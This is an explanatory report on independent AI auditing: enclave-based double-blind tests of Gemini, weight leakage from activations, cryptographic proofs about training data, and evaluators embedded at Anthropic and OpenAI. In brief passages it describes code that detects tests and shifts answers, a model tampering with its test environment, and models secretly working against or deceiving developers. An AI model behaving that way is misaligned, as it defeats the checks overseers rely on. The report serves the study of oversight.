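On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first tests of this kind in which both the developer and the auditor had real secrets to protect. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The auditor in the main test was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, supplied the questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, designed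 to elicit harmful content relevant to Singapore.

AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The contractors who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and most members of the MLCommons working groups had not seen them.

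The virtual machine ran in Google's cloud inside Confidential Space, Google's product for computing on data from several owners. It had an Intel processor, whose TDX feature encrypts memory, and one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google's own software ran the model and exchanged messages with the rest of the system through a local channel rather than over a network.

PySyft coordinated the test. Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

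1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor prepares the prompts and the test code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a fake model or fake prompts to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secret files.
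6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code, and the result goes to the side or sides they chose in advance.

The sixth step is difficult because the code may be secret. Google doesn't want to reveal how it runs Gemini, and an auditor may not want to reveal how it scores the answers. But each side needs to know that its data won't leak through the other's code. This is easy to check in Yao's millionaires' problem because both millionaires can read the whole program.

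Trask and colleagues propose a solution based on the fact that even secret code consists of simple operations. A language model's code mostly adds and multiplies tables of numbers, using public libraries such as PyTorch. These operations aren't trade secrets, though their order may be. The developer can therefore black out parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. None of the approved operations can send anything over a network, so the auditor knows that the hidden code can't transmit the prompts.

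This check covers where the data goes, not whether the model behaves normally. Hidden code using only approved arithmetic could still detect test questions and make the answers more cautious, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. To rule that out, the auditor would have to compare the answers with those an ordinary customer gets, or check that the same code serves the public.

AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them, decrypted the answers itself, and had its own staff grade them. The table combines information from the technical paper and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which draws on AVERI's report about the pilot.

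| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | had them | could not see them |
| Code that runs the model | had it | could not inspect all of it |
| Test prompts | could not see them | had them |
| Gemini's answers | could not see them | decrypted and graded them |
| Findings | received a confidential report | wrote the report |

The public learned how the test worked, but nobody published a score for Gemini. AVERI's report to Google contained mostly qualitative findings, with some small-scale figures. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but not about whether Gemini is safe.

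AVERI received every answer in full, not just a total score. This let human graders judge subtle cases but released more information about the model. A few hundred answers reveal hardly anything that a paying customer couldn't learn. If an auditor could run millions of prompts, the developer might want the enclave to grade the answers and release only the score.

### What Google still controlled

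*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), by three Google researchers, states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper, which all three helped write, is more careful and names three weaknesses.

First, Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary components that did more than call public library functions. Rewriting them would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and syft-restrict could not check all of it. Google told AVERI about this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it. AVERI had to rely on the rest of the enclave to stop the unchecked code from leaking data.

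Second, nobody outside Google could reproduce the operating system exactly. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same source gets a different file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave ran the version Google had named, but could not confirm its contents by its own calculation.

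Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, which also owned the model and ran the cloud. Normally an enclave's secrecy fails only if the cloud operator colludes with the chip maker. Here, a false result from Google's verification service could have misled AVERI without help from Intel or Nvidia.

There is no sign that Google abused this position, and it would have gained little from seeing a few safety prompts. The pilot was also an improvement, because auditors had previously relied on Google's contracts and its promise not to log their questions. But Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. An intelligence agency with secret prompts about unpatched software flaws should demand more than AVERI did.

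The simplest remedy for the third weakness is to check the chip makers' signatures independently. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the verification services in the 2024 trial, but anyone could have run them. Another option is to use a different company's cloud. The developer would then have to send its weights, even if well encrypted, to a competitor's data center, and Google would probably be less willing to do that than to test its model on its own cloud.

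Whoever hosts the enclave can also switch it off. A shutdown reveals nothing, but a developer that expected a bad result could stop the test and blame a technical fault. As with MPC panels that need every operator to take part, the rules would have to treat an unexplained shutdown as a refusal to be audited.

A successful test does not prove that customers get the model that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a system in which the enclave signs the test result and posts it to a public registry. Customers can then check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

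The paper gives no running time for the Gemini test. It estimates that the enclave slows the model by less than 5%, citing a 2023 article by Nvidia, which sells the chips. Chrapek and colleagues measured a similar slowdown of 4% to 8%. Trask and colleagues consider the slowdown a minor problem. They say the main bottleneck is the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, as OpenMined also found with GPT-2.

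This work will grow if audits become routine. MINT Research reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance with its AI safety law. If each audit needs new contracts and a new review of the developer's code, small auditors may be unable to afford the work. Trask and colleagues want something as simple as the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates. That would require standard test programs that developers and auditors review once and use many times.

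It also matters who carries out and pays for such work. Half of the technical paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Google among PySyft's early funders. AVERI took no payment for the test. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

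Larger models will be harder to test. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each. The most advanced models need many chips, often in several machines, and every connection between them has to be encrypted. Trask and colleagues plan to try this next. In their 2024 report, they warned of a new kind of leak in such clusters, since the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model's design.

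They also speculate that enclaves could help contain a very capable model during a dangerous test. If the model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the measurement would no longer match and the machine would stop. That would require continuous checks, because the measurement they describe takes place when the software loads and would not detect later changes in memory.

### Reading a model's internals

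The tests so far are "black-box" tests, in which the auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers. They can miss an ability that the developer has hidden behind a password. To find it, an auditor may need to see the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding framework, calls access to the weights, design and full activations "white-box" access, and says that outsiders currently get very little of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds broad agreement that deeper access allows better scrutiny, but also finds that existing secure facilities fall short of what is possible.

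Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has been designing such a facility. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) made the case for it, and an ICML 2026 paper, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, sets out the architecture. The model sits in an enclave. Auditors request measurements of its internals through a standard interface, without seeing its raw parameters, and a controlled exit limits what information can leave. The paper describes three ways to divide control of the facility, so that developers can choose whom they have to trust.

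McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four kinds of measurement that the design supports:

- The auditor can record activations, for example to look for a pattern that appears when the model gives a false answer.
- It can change activations during a run and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which researchers call steering.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, it can see which groups of parameters handle a question.
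- It can calculate how strongly each part of a prompt influenced the answer.

The controlled exit is essential because activations can reveal weights. Suppose one step of a model multiplies two numbers by a hidden two-by-two table of weights. If an auditor sees 1 and 0 go in and 2 and 5 come out, then 2 and 5 are the first column of the table. If 0 and 1 then go in and 1 and 3 come out, the second column is 1 and 3, and the auditor has the whole table. Real inputs are not simple ones and zeros, but the auditor can still recover the table by solving a set of equations. For a table that takes in 6,000 numbers, recordings of about 6,000 suitably varied tokens, the length of a long article, would be enough.

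The volume of data is another warning sign. For a model with 80 layers that represents each token as 6,000 two-byte numbers, recording every layer's output produces almost a megabyte per token. Recording 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each would produce 288 gigabytes, which is comparable to the size of a large model's weights. The auditor could instead run its analysis inside the enclave and take out one four-byte score per answer, or 4 kilobytes in total. A strict limit on output size is crude, but a 4-kilobyte limit would prevent anyone from copying out hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

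A strict limit also makes research harder, because an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't know in advance which score to compute and may want to explore the activations freely. The exit would suit an established test for a known warning sign much better than an open-ended search.

According to the ICML paper's abstract, the enclave technology is ready for production use, but the interface for auditors is still a design that has to be built and tested.

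### Why the measurements slowed the model down

Pour Demain has tested part of the idea on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. It combined the enclave with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute for recording activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave, report that running the instrumented model inside it made the model 33% to 38% slower. Tinfoil sells this service, so it has a reason to show that it works well, but the reported slowdown is much larger than the 5% to 7% it quotes for ordinary use.

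The enclave causes most of the difference only indirectly. When a graphics chip runs a language model, the computer's main processor sends it hundreds of instructions for each token. In confidential mode, the chip calculates at nearly full speed, but everything that passes between it and the main processor has to be encrypted, so each message takes longer.

Ordinary software avoids most of these messages by recording the sequence of instructions once. The processor then sends a single command per token to replay the recording. But vllm-lens copies the activations with small pieces of Python code that don't run during a replay, so it turns off the recording. The processor then has to send every instruction separately.

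McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the two effects with timings that seem to come from a different model:

| How the model ran | Without protection | With protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate instructions with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For GLM-5.1, the slowdown was 6.7% with recorded instructions and 33.4% with vllm-lens.

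Most of the extra slowdown appears as soon as the instructions go out separately, before vllm-lens records anything. Protection adds about 0.05 seconds when the instructions are recorded and about 0.5 seconds when they aren't. Copying the activations adds a few percentage points at most. (Without protection, the version with vllm-lens was even slightly faster, so differences of a percent or two are probably noise.)

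The percentages also don't include the larger slowdown from turning off the recording, which makes the model 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. The full combination takes almost five times as long as a normal, unprotected run. An auditor can accept that for an occasional inspection of a few thousand prompts.

Better tools should remove much of the delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers under examination. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) goes further, with a system designed to detect misuse while a model is running. The system records the instruction to copy activations along with the other instructions, so every replay copies the activations to a fixed place in the chip's memory. It also counts the copies and refuses the request if one is missing. An auditor could use this count as evidence that the recording was complete.

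Newer chips may help too. NVIDIA attributes most of the slowdown on its Blackwell chips to the delay in submitting work, which affects small tasks most. Attestation usually happens once at the start and doesn't slow individual answers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) concludes that changes to software and settings can remove most of the slowdown. Auditors are well placed to benefit because their questions are usually independent, so the chip can process many together.

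Enclaves are much less attractive without a protected graphics chip. The *Attestable Audits* prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. Its tests cost 2.2 times as much as they would on an unprotected processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip.

### How far to trust the hardware

An enclave's security depends on a lot of new software that few outsiders have examined. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, treats enclaves as a useful addition to encrypting stored data and data in transit, since they prevent a cloud administrator from simply reading a customer's memory. It also warns users about the limits and remaining risks of current products.

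Published reviews show how much can go wrong in the layers above the chip. The security firm Trail of Bits reported 28 findings when it examined the enclave system that WhatsApp built to run AI on users' private messages. These weren't 28 hardware failures, and the number may only reflect a thorough review. But WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has far more security engineers than any AI auditor, so a small nonprofit that builds its own enclave system should expect to make mistakes too.

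Another firm, NCC Group, has published a review of Confidential Space, the product that the Gemini pilot used. An auditor can rely on such a review only for the version that the reviewers examined. If the builds were reproducible, the auditor could compile that version and check that the enclave reports the same measurement. But nobody outside Google can reproduce them, so the auditor has to take Google's word for part of the link between the reviewed version and the one running in the enclave.

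Researchers have also broken into enclaves by physically attacking the hardware, so the protection is weakest against whoever hosts the machine. In the Gemini pilot, Google was the host and already had the weights, so only the prompts were at risk. If an auditor hosted the enclave, the weights would be at risk instead. Developers will probably insist on hosting it themselves, because the weights are their most valuable asset. That is acceptable if the auditor can replace the prompts after a leak, but an auditor whose prompts describe how to build a weapon should want a host that neither side controls.

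## What a model was trained on

A test score can't tell a novelist whether a developer trained its model on their book. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data in the EU, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the summaries are meant to support the enforcement of copyright and data protection law. But the developer writes the summary, and a summary doesn't list every work. An auditor could get firmer answers to four separate questions:

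- Is this work in the dataset the developer declared?
- Is it absent from that dataset?
- Does the dataset have a stated property, such as at least 90% licensed text?
- Did the developer train this model on that dataset and nothing else?

Searching the training data for particular works and measuring the data's properties involve only the data and take a manageable amount of computing. The last question involves the whole training run, and nobody can yet give a cryptographic proof of a whole training run for a large model.

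### Looking up one work

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. xD used it to match users. A slightly different version suits a developer that has to answer many rightsholders.

Suppose a hash function has turned the dataset's three works into the numbers 3, 6 and 13. As in the xD example, encrypting a number means raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. The developer's secret power is 5, which turns these numbers into 13, 2 and 4. The developer publishes them in sorted order, as 2, 4, 13.

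A publisher wants to look up two works, numbers 6 and 4, without telling the developer which they are. The publisher first disguises the numbers by raising them to its own secret power, 3.

| Step | Work 6 | Work 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher raises it to the power 3 | 9 | 18 |
| The developer raises the result to the power 5 | 8 | 3 |
| The publisher removes its own power | 2 | 12 |
| Is the result on the list 2, 4, 13? | yes | no |

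For these numbers, raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3. The publisher learns that the dataset contains work 6 but not work 4. With numbers of realistic size, the developer can't tell which works the publisher looked up, and the publisher can't read the rest of the developer's list.

The developer could give wrong answers by using a different power for the lookup than it used for the published list, so it also has to give a short zero-knowledge proof that the two are the same. The published list then serves as a commitment, because the developer can't add or remove a work without changing the list.

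The publisher could also misuse the system, for example by looking up someone's medical record to find out whether the developer has it. The rules should therefore restrict lookups to works that a copyright registry has signed for.

If each encryption takes a tenth of a millisecond, a dataset of 10 billion documents takes about 280 hours on one processor core. At 32 bytes per entry, the list takes up 320 gigabytes. Any leading developer could handle this much computation and storage.

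### Proving that a work is absent

A publisher with the whole list can see that 12 is missing. If the list is too long to send, or the developer doesn't want to publish it, the publisher needs a proof of non-membership.

The developer sorts the list and hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which it makes public. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. To prove that 12 is missing, the developer reveals the entries 4 and 13 and the few hashes that link them to the public one. The publisher can check that these are the second and third entries. Since the list is sorted and nothing comes between them, it can't contain 12. For a billion entries, the proof is about 2 kilobytes.

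The developer must also prove once that the whole list is sorted, because otherwise it could hide 12 at the end. To request the proof, the publisher has to reveal the number 12, which the developer can use to identify the work, though this hardly matters for a published novel.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved the problem of proving that a developer did not train on a given work. A non-membership proof shows only that the work is absent from the dataset the developer declared, and a developer that trained on a pirated copy can leave that copy out of the declaration.

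### Edited copies

Changing one character of a work gives it a completely different hash. An exact lookup would therefore miss a novel that a website had split into chapters or scanned with a few spelling mistakes.

Approximate matching compares smaller pieces. Take the sentence "the old clock in the hall struck nine". It contains six runs of three words: "the old clock", "old clock in" and so on. If someone replaces "hall" with "kitchen", three of the six runs stay the same. The two versions have nine different runs between them, so their similarity is

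shared runs / all different runs = 3/9 = 33%.

In a whole novel, changing one word affects only three runs out of perhaps 100,000, so the similarity stays close to 100%.

This takes far more computing. A dataset with 20 trillion runs needs 2,000 times as many encryptions as one with 10 billion whole documents, or about 560,000 core-hours and a 640-terabyte list. Keeping only 100 runs per document, chosen by a fixed rule, cuts this to 100 times what an exact lookup needs, but a few pages copied into a long document could then go unnoticed.

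Short runs also leak more of the dataset. Anyone who knows two words of a private text can look up every possible third word until one matches, then move along by a word and repeat. Enough lookups would reconstruct the dataset. The system therefore has to limit the number of lookups and return only a verdict for the whole work. Someone also has to choose the threshold for that verdict, because book reviews legitimately share some runs with the book.

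Comparing images requires a neural network that turns each one into a list of numbers describing its features. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that can prove every image in a hidden training set differs from a rightsholder's image by this measure. The proof for 1,020 images of flowers cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. At that price, a billion images would cost more than $100 million, although a developer could save money on later requests by reusing the computed features.

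### Proving what the dataset is like

To prove that at least 90% of the text is licensed, the developer gives each document a hidden label, 1 for licensed and 0 for unlicensed. The servers multiply each label by the document's length, add up the results and compare the sum with 90% of the total length. Counting documents instead would be misleading. In a dataset of nine licensed 1,000-word articles and one unlicensed 91,000-word novel, 90% of the documents are licensed but only 9% of the text.

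A developer could mark a pirated book as licensed, so the servers should also check the rightsholder's signature on each licence, just as they would check a chip supplier's signature.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) tested proofs of this kind on small datasets. One test checked whether the proportion of women in census records matched a required value. Two servers held shares of the data, and checking the proportion took only about 10 megabytes of messages.

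The auditor also needs to know that the model was trained on this data. Duddu and colleagues therefore had the same servers train the model on the same shares. For tiny neural networks, this took 18 to 35 minutes and required 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of messages. *Laminator* (2024) instead uses an enclave to sign the dataset's properties together with the dataset's hash.

Duddu and colleagues also tried to infer the proportion from the finished model. The auditor trains 1,000 models on data with known proportions, then trains a classifier to recognise each proportion from the weights in a model's first layer. This worked well at the extremes, such as data with no women, but poorly in the middle. When the classifier was set to wrongly accept only 5% of models, it accepted just 13% of the models trained on data that was about half women.

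A developer could also fool the classifier by slightly altering the model's first layer. Training the classifier on altered models helped, but for some proportions it still accepted about a third of them. Duddu and colleagues suggest using the classifier as a first filter and the cryptographic method for appeals or random checks. Neither method is practical for a leading developer. The classifier would require the auditor to see some of the weights and train 1,000 large models for comparison, and the cryptographic method would require training the model under MPC.

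### How ZkAudit proves training

In each step of training, a model processes a batch of examples, works out how much each weight contributed to its errors, and adjusts the weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training covers all of this arithmetic, and each step has to start from the weights that the previous one produced. ZkAudit does it as follows:

1. The developer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
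2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which the model sees the examples, because a developer that chose the order itself could use it to plant hidden behaviour.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and proves that it carried out each step correctly.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a question about the data or the weights. The developer publishes the answer with a proof that it used the data and weights it committed to.

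Like proofs of test scores, these proofs round the model's numbers. Rounding does more harm in training, because training often changes a weight by so little that coarse rounding would erase the change. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore let the developer choose the precision. The table shows how long it took to prove one training step on a single example.

| Binary digits after the point | Image classifier | Film recommender |
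|---|---|---|
| 11 | not given | 3.2 s |
| 12 | 47.5 s | 5.5 s |
| 13 | 87.8 s | 10.5 s |
| 14 | 167.0 s | 23.8 s |
| 15 | 328.3 s | not given |

Each extra digit roughly doubles the time, because the proof relies on lookup tables that double in size. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds or less.

The image classifiers were versions of MobileNet v2, a small network designed for phones. With enough precision, they were almost as accurate as after ordinary training:

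| Dataset | Training images | Ordinary training | Provable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

The recommender learned from 900,188 film ratings and was as accurate as one trained the ordinary way. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the costs from computer rental prices. Proving a whole training run cost as little as $282 if the developer accepted a loss of up to 1% in accuracy. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film cost $0.42 for an answer accurate to 5 percentage points, or $10.59 for one accurate to 1 point. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, tested how the recommendations would change if the inputs were different, which required proving two training runs.

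These were good results for 2024, but the models had only a few million weights. ZkAudit also reveals the model's design, and it can't detect a developer that deliberately puts harmful examples in its own dataset.

### From image classifiers to language models

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a training run is long, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the results of the last. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took almost 15 minutes to prove one step for an image model with 10 million weights.

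Newer systems handle models with billions of weights by proving only fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so the developer can reuse its commitment to the frozen weights at every step.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. On one Nvidia A100 chip, proving a step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking took less than 4 seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, later measured the same system, now named VeriLoRA. With 2,048 tokens of text, proving a step took 253 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-weight one. Checking took 40 and 47 seconds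 respectively, much longer than in the original tests.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) links its proofs to a committed dataset and to quotas on the data, so the proof can include a rule about what the model may learn from. According to Xia and colleagues, the system proves a step in 17 to 31 seconds on two to four chips, but the model's size is not reported.

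A fine-tuning proof covers only the last stage of training. A company could prove that it fine-tuned a model using only its own licensed documents, even if the original developer had trained that model on pirated books.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent system with "proof of training" in its name, proves a finished model's test score. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens, counting only the main operations. The proof doesn't cover training, so the time it takes doesn't depend on the length of training, and it doesn't directly prove anything about the training data. Test scores can still provide indirect evidence about that data.

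### The distance to a frontier training run

Xia and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of what it would take to prove a frontier training run. They report that proving the step for the 7-billion-weight model took about 11,100 times as long as the step itself, which would mean the step took 23 milliseconds.

That is too fast for the whole model. A LoRA step needs about four operations per weight for each token, or 5.7 × 10¹³ in total, which would take an A100 at least 180 milliseconds. The timed step therefore probably covered only part of the model, perhaps a single layer. If the proof covered the same part, the slowdown is a factor of 11,100. If it covered the whole model, a fairer comparison is with a full-model step on an A100 running at 40% of its top speed, which gives a factor of about 550.

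Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models was 25,000 H100 chips running for 84 days. The table shows this estimate multiplied by each slowdown, assuming that newer chips speed up proving and training equally.

| | Slowdown of 550 | Slowdown of 11,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the same 25,000 chips | 130 years | 2,600 years |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $55 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The true figures would be higher, because full training changes every weight at every step and the developer would have to keep making new commitments. Even the lower estimate rules out a proof of the whole run. Provers would have to become at least several hundred times faster before proving a run took no more computation than training.

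Some of the speedup could come from better hardware. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for speeding up proofs and found that only three had been tested on machine learning. Software changes don't always help. When Xia's team made four promising changes to zkLLM, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

### Rerunning part of the training

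*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes much less computation but gives up cryptographic certainty. The developer hands over a record of the training run, containing the training data, the code and the copies of the weights saved during training. The checker looks for signs of forgery and repeats selected parts of the run. The checker must see the whole record, so the method offers no confidentiality of its own.

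Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*),

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the items and *r* is a short random number. The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps one item for another, the seed changes and the whole order with it. The saved weights then no longer fit the record.

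A model briefly predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so the checker can test whether each saved copy of the model fits the training data the developer reported. The checker compares the copy's errors on the text it has supposedly just learned with its errors on text kept out of training. If the developer invented the copy or skipped much of the data, the usual advantage on the supposedly learned text is missing. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

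The checker then retrains the model between any two copies that look suspicious, which takes extra computation. The result should come close to the later copy but won't match it exactly, because chips introduce small random differences.

Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. It exposed a record that joined two separate runs and one that filled a gap with invented weights. It also detected a developer that had skipped 5% of the data in one stretch.

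Secretly added data is harder to find, because the checker can't test the model on text it doesn't have. When Choi and colleagues increased the data in one stretch by half, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong. Adding 5% computer code to ordinary web text was also detectable. A developer can hide the unusual movement by replacing some declared data with the secret data, but the test for skipped data can then flag that stretch for retraining. The method can still miss a modest amount of data added to only a few stretches. If no test flags them, the checker has to choose which stretches to retrain at random. GPT-2's record had 18 stretches, so retraining two would find a single bad one only one time in nine.

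A single book is far too small to find this way. A novel of 130,000 tokens is about one part in 200 million of a 27-trillion-token dataset, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training and the developer can't hash it beforehand.

The method suits a regulator that wants to know whether a developer has hidden a large body of data, such as a collection of biology papers. Choi and colleagues suggest rerunning the training on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, to protect the developer's secrets. Xia and colleagues describe a similar system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats a random sample inside an enclave. The system added 11% to 36% overhead to training.

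### Adding a lookup to the public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), from Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, offers a framework for judging the quality of these summaries. But even a very good summary would not tell a novelist whether a model was trained on a particular book.

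The most useful addition would be an encrypted list of the dataset's contents, published with the summary. Authors could then look up their own works without the developer having to reveal the rest. Exact lookup takes little enough computation to require now, and approximate matching for registered works could follow.

A dishonest developer could still leave books off the list. But it would then have made a specific false statement about each one, which an employee, a leaked file or a court order could later expose. A developer that gives only a vague summary runs much less risk of being caught.

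An author who doubts the list could also use the test that Liang and colleagues describe. The developer would prove how well its model predicts several passages from the published novel and several from an unpublished chapter by the same author. If the model predicts the published passages much better, they were probably in its training data. They might have come from reviews or quotations rather than the novel itself, so the author should choose passages that nobody is likely to have quoted. Poor predictions wouldn't show that the novel was left out, because models don't memorise all their training data.

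## Open-ended questions: outside staff and AI reviewers

Every method described so far requires someone to specify the question in advance. Servers can't add up chips until the participants agree on what counts as a chip, and a proof of a test score covers only that test. Some of the most important questions about AI developers can't be specified in advance this way.

### Questions without a formula

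Suppose an auditor wants to know whether managers overruled the safety staff before releasing a model. A protocol could count the releases that went ahead while a safety engineer's objection was still marked open. But an engineer may close an objection because a manager answered it well, or because the manager was losing patience, and the record looks the same either way. Once staff know what the protocol counts, they may also raise objections in person instead of recording them. To find out what happened, the auditor would have to read the discussion and talk to the engineer.

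It is equally hard to write a formula for whether a risk report is candid. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version. There, its central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above twofold plausible.

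METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic could have given a valid zero-knowledge proof that this figure was below 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

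In a May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Secure computation could have averaged the survey answers correctly, but the average would have been equally weak evidence.

Auditors can also miss a problem because they don't think to ask about it. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.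 An auditor who wrote questions before the incident might well have asked only about the finished model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is further along than the science it depends on. Companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, auditors need to explore before they can write good questions.

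### Evaluators inside the company

The main alternative is to let outsiders work inside the company under contract. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions.

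*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. METR can disclose that Anthropic has required them and whether its findings depend heavily on the redacted material.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. On 16 November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The table also draws on the assessors' own announcements.

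| Assessor | What it examines | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Not given |

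NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

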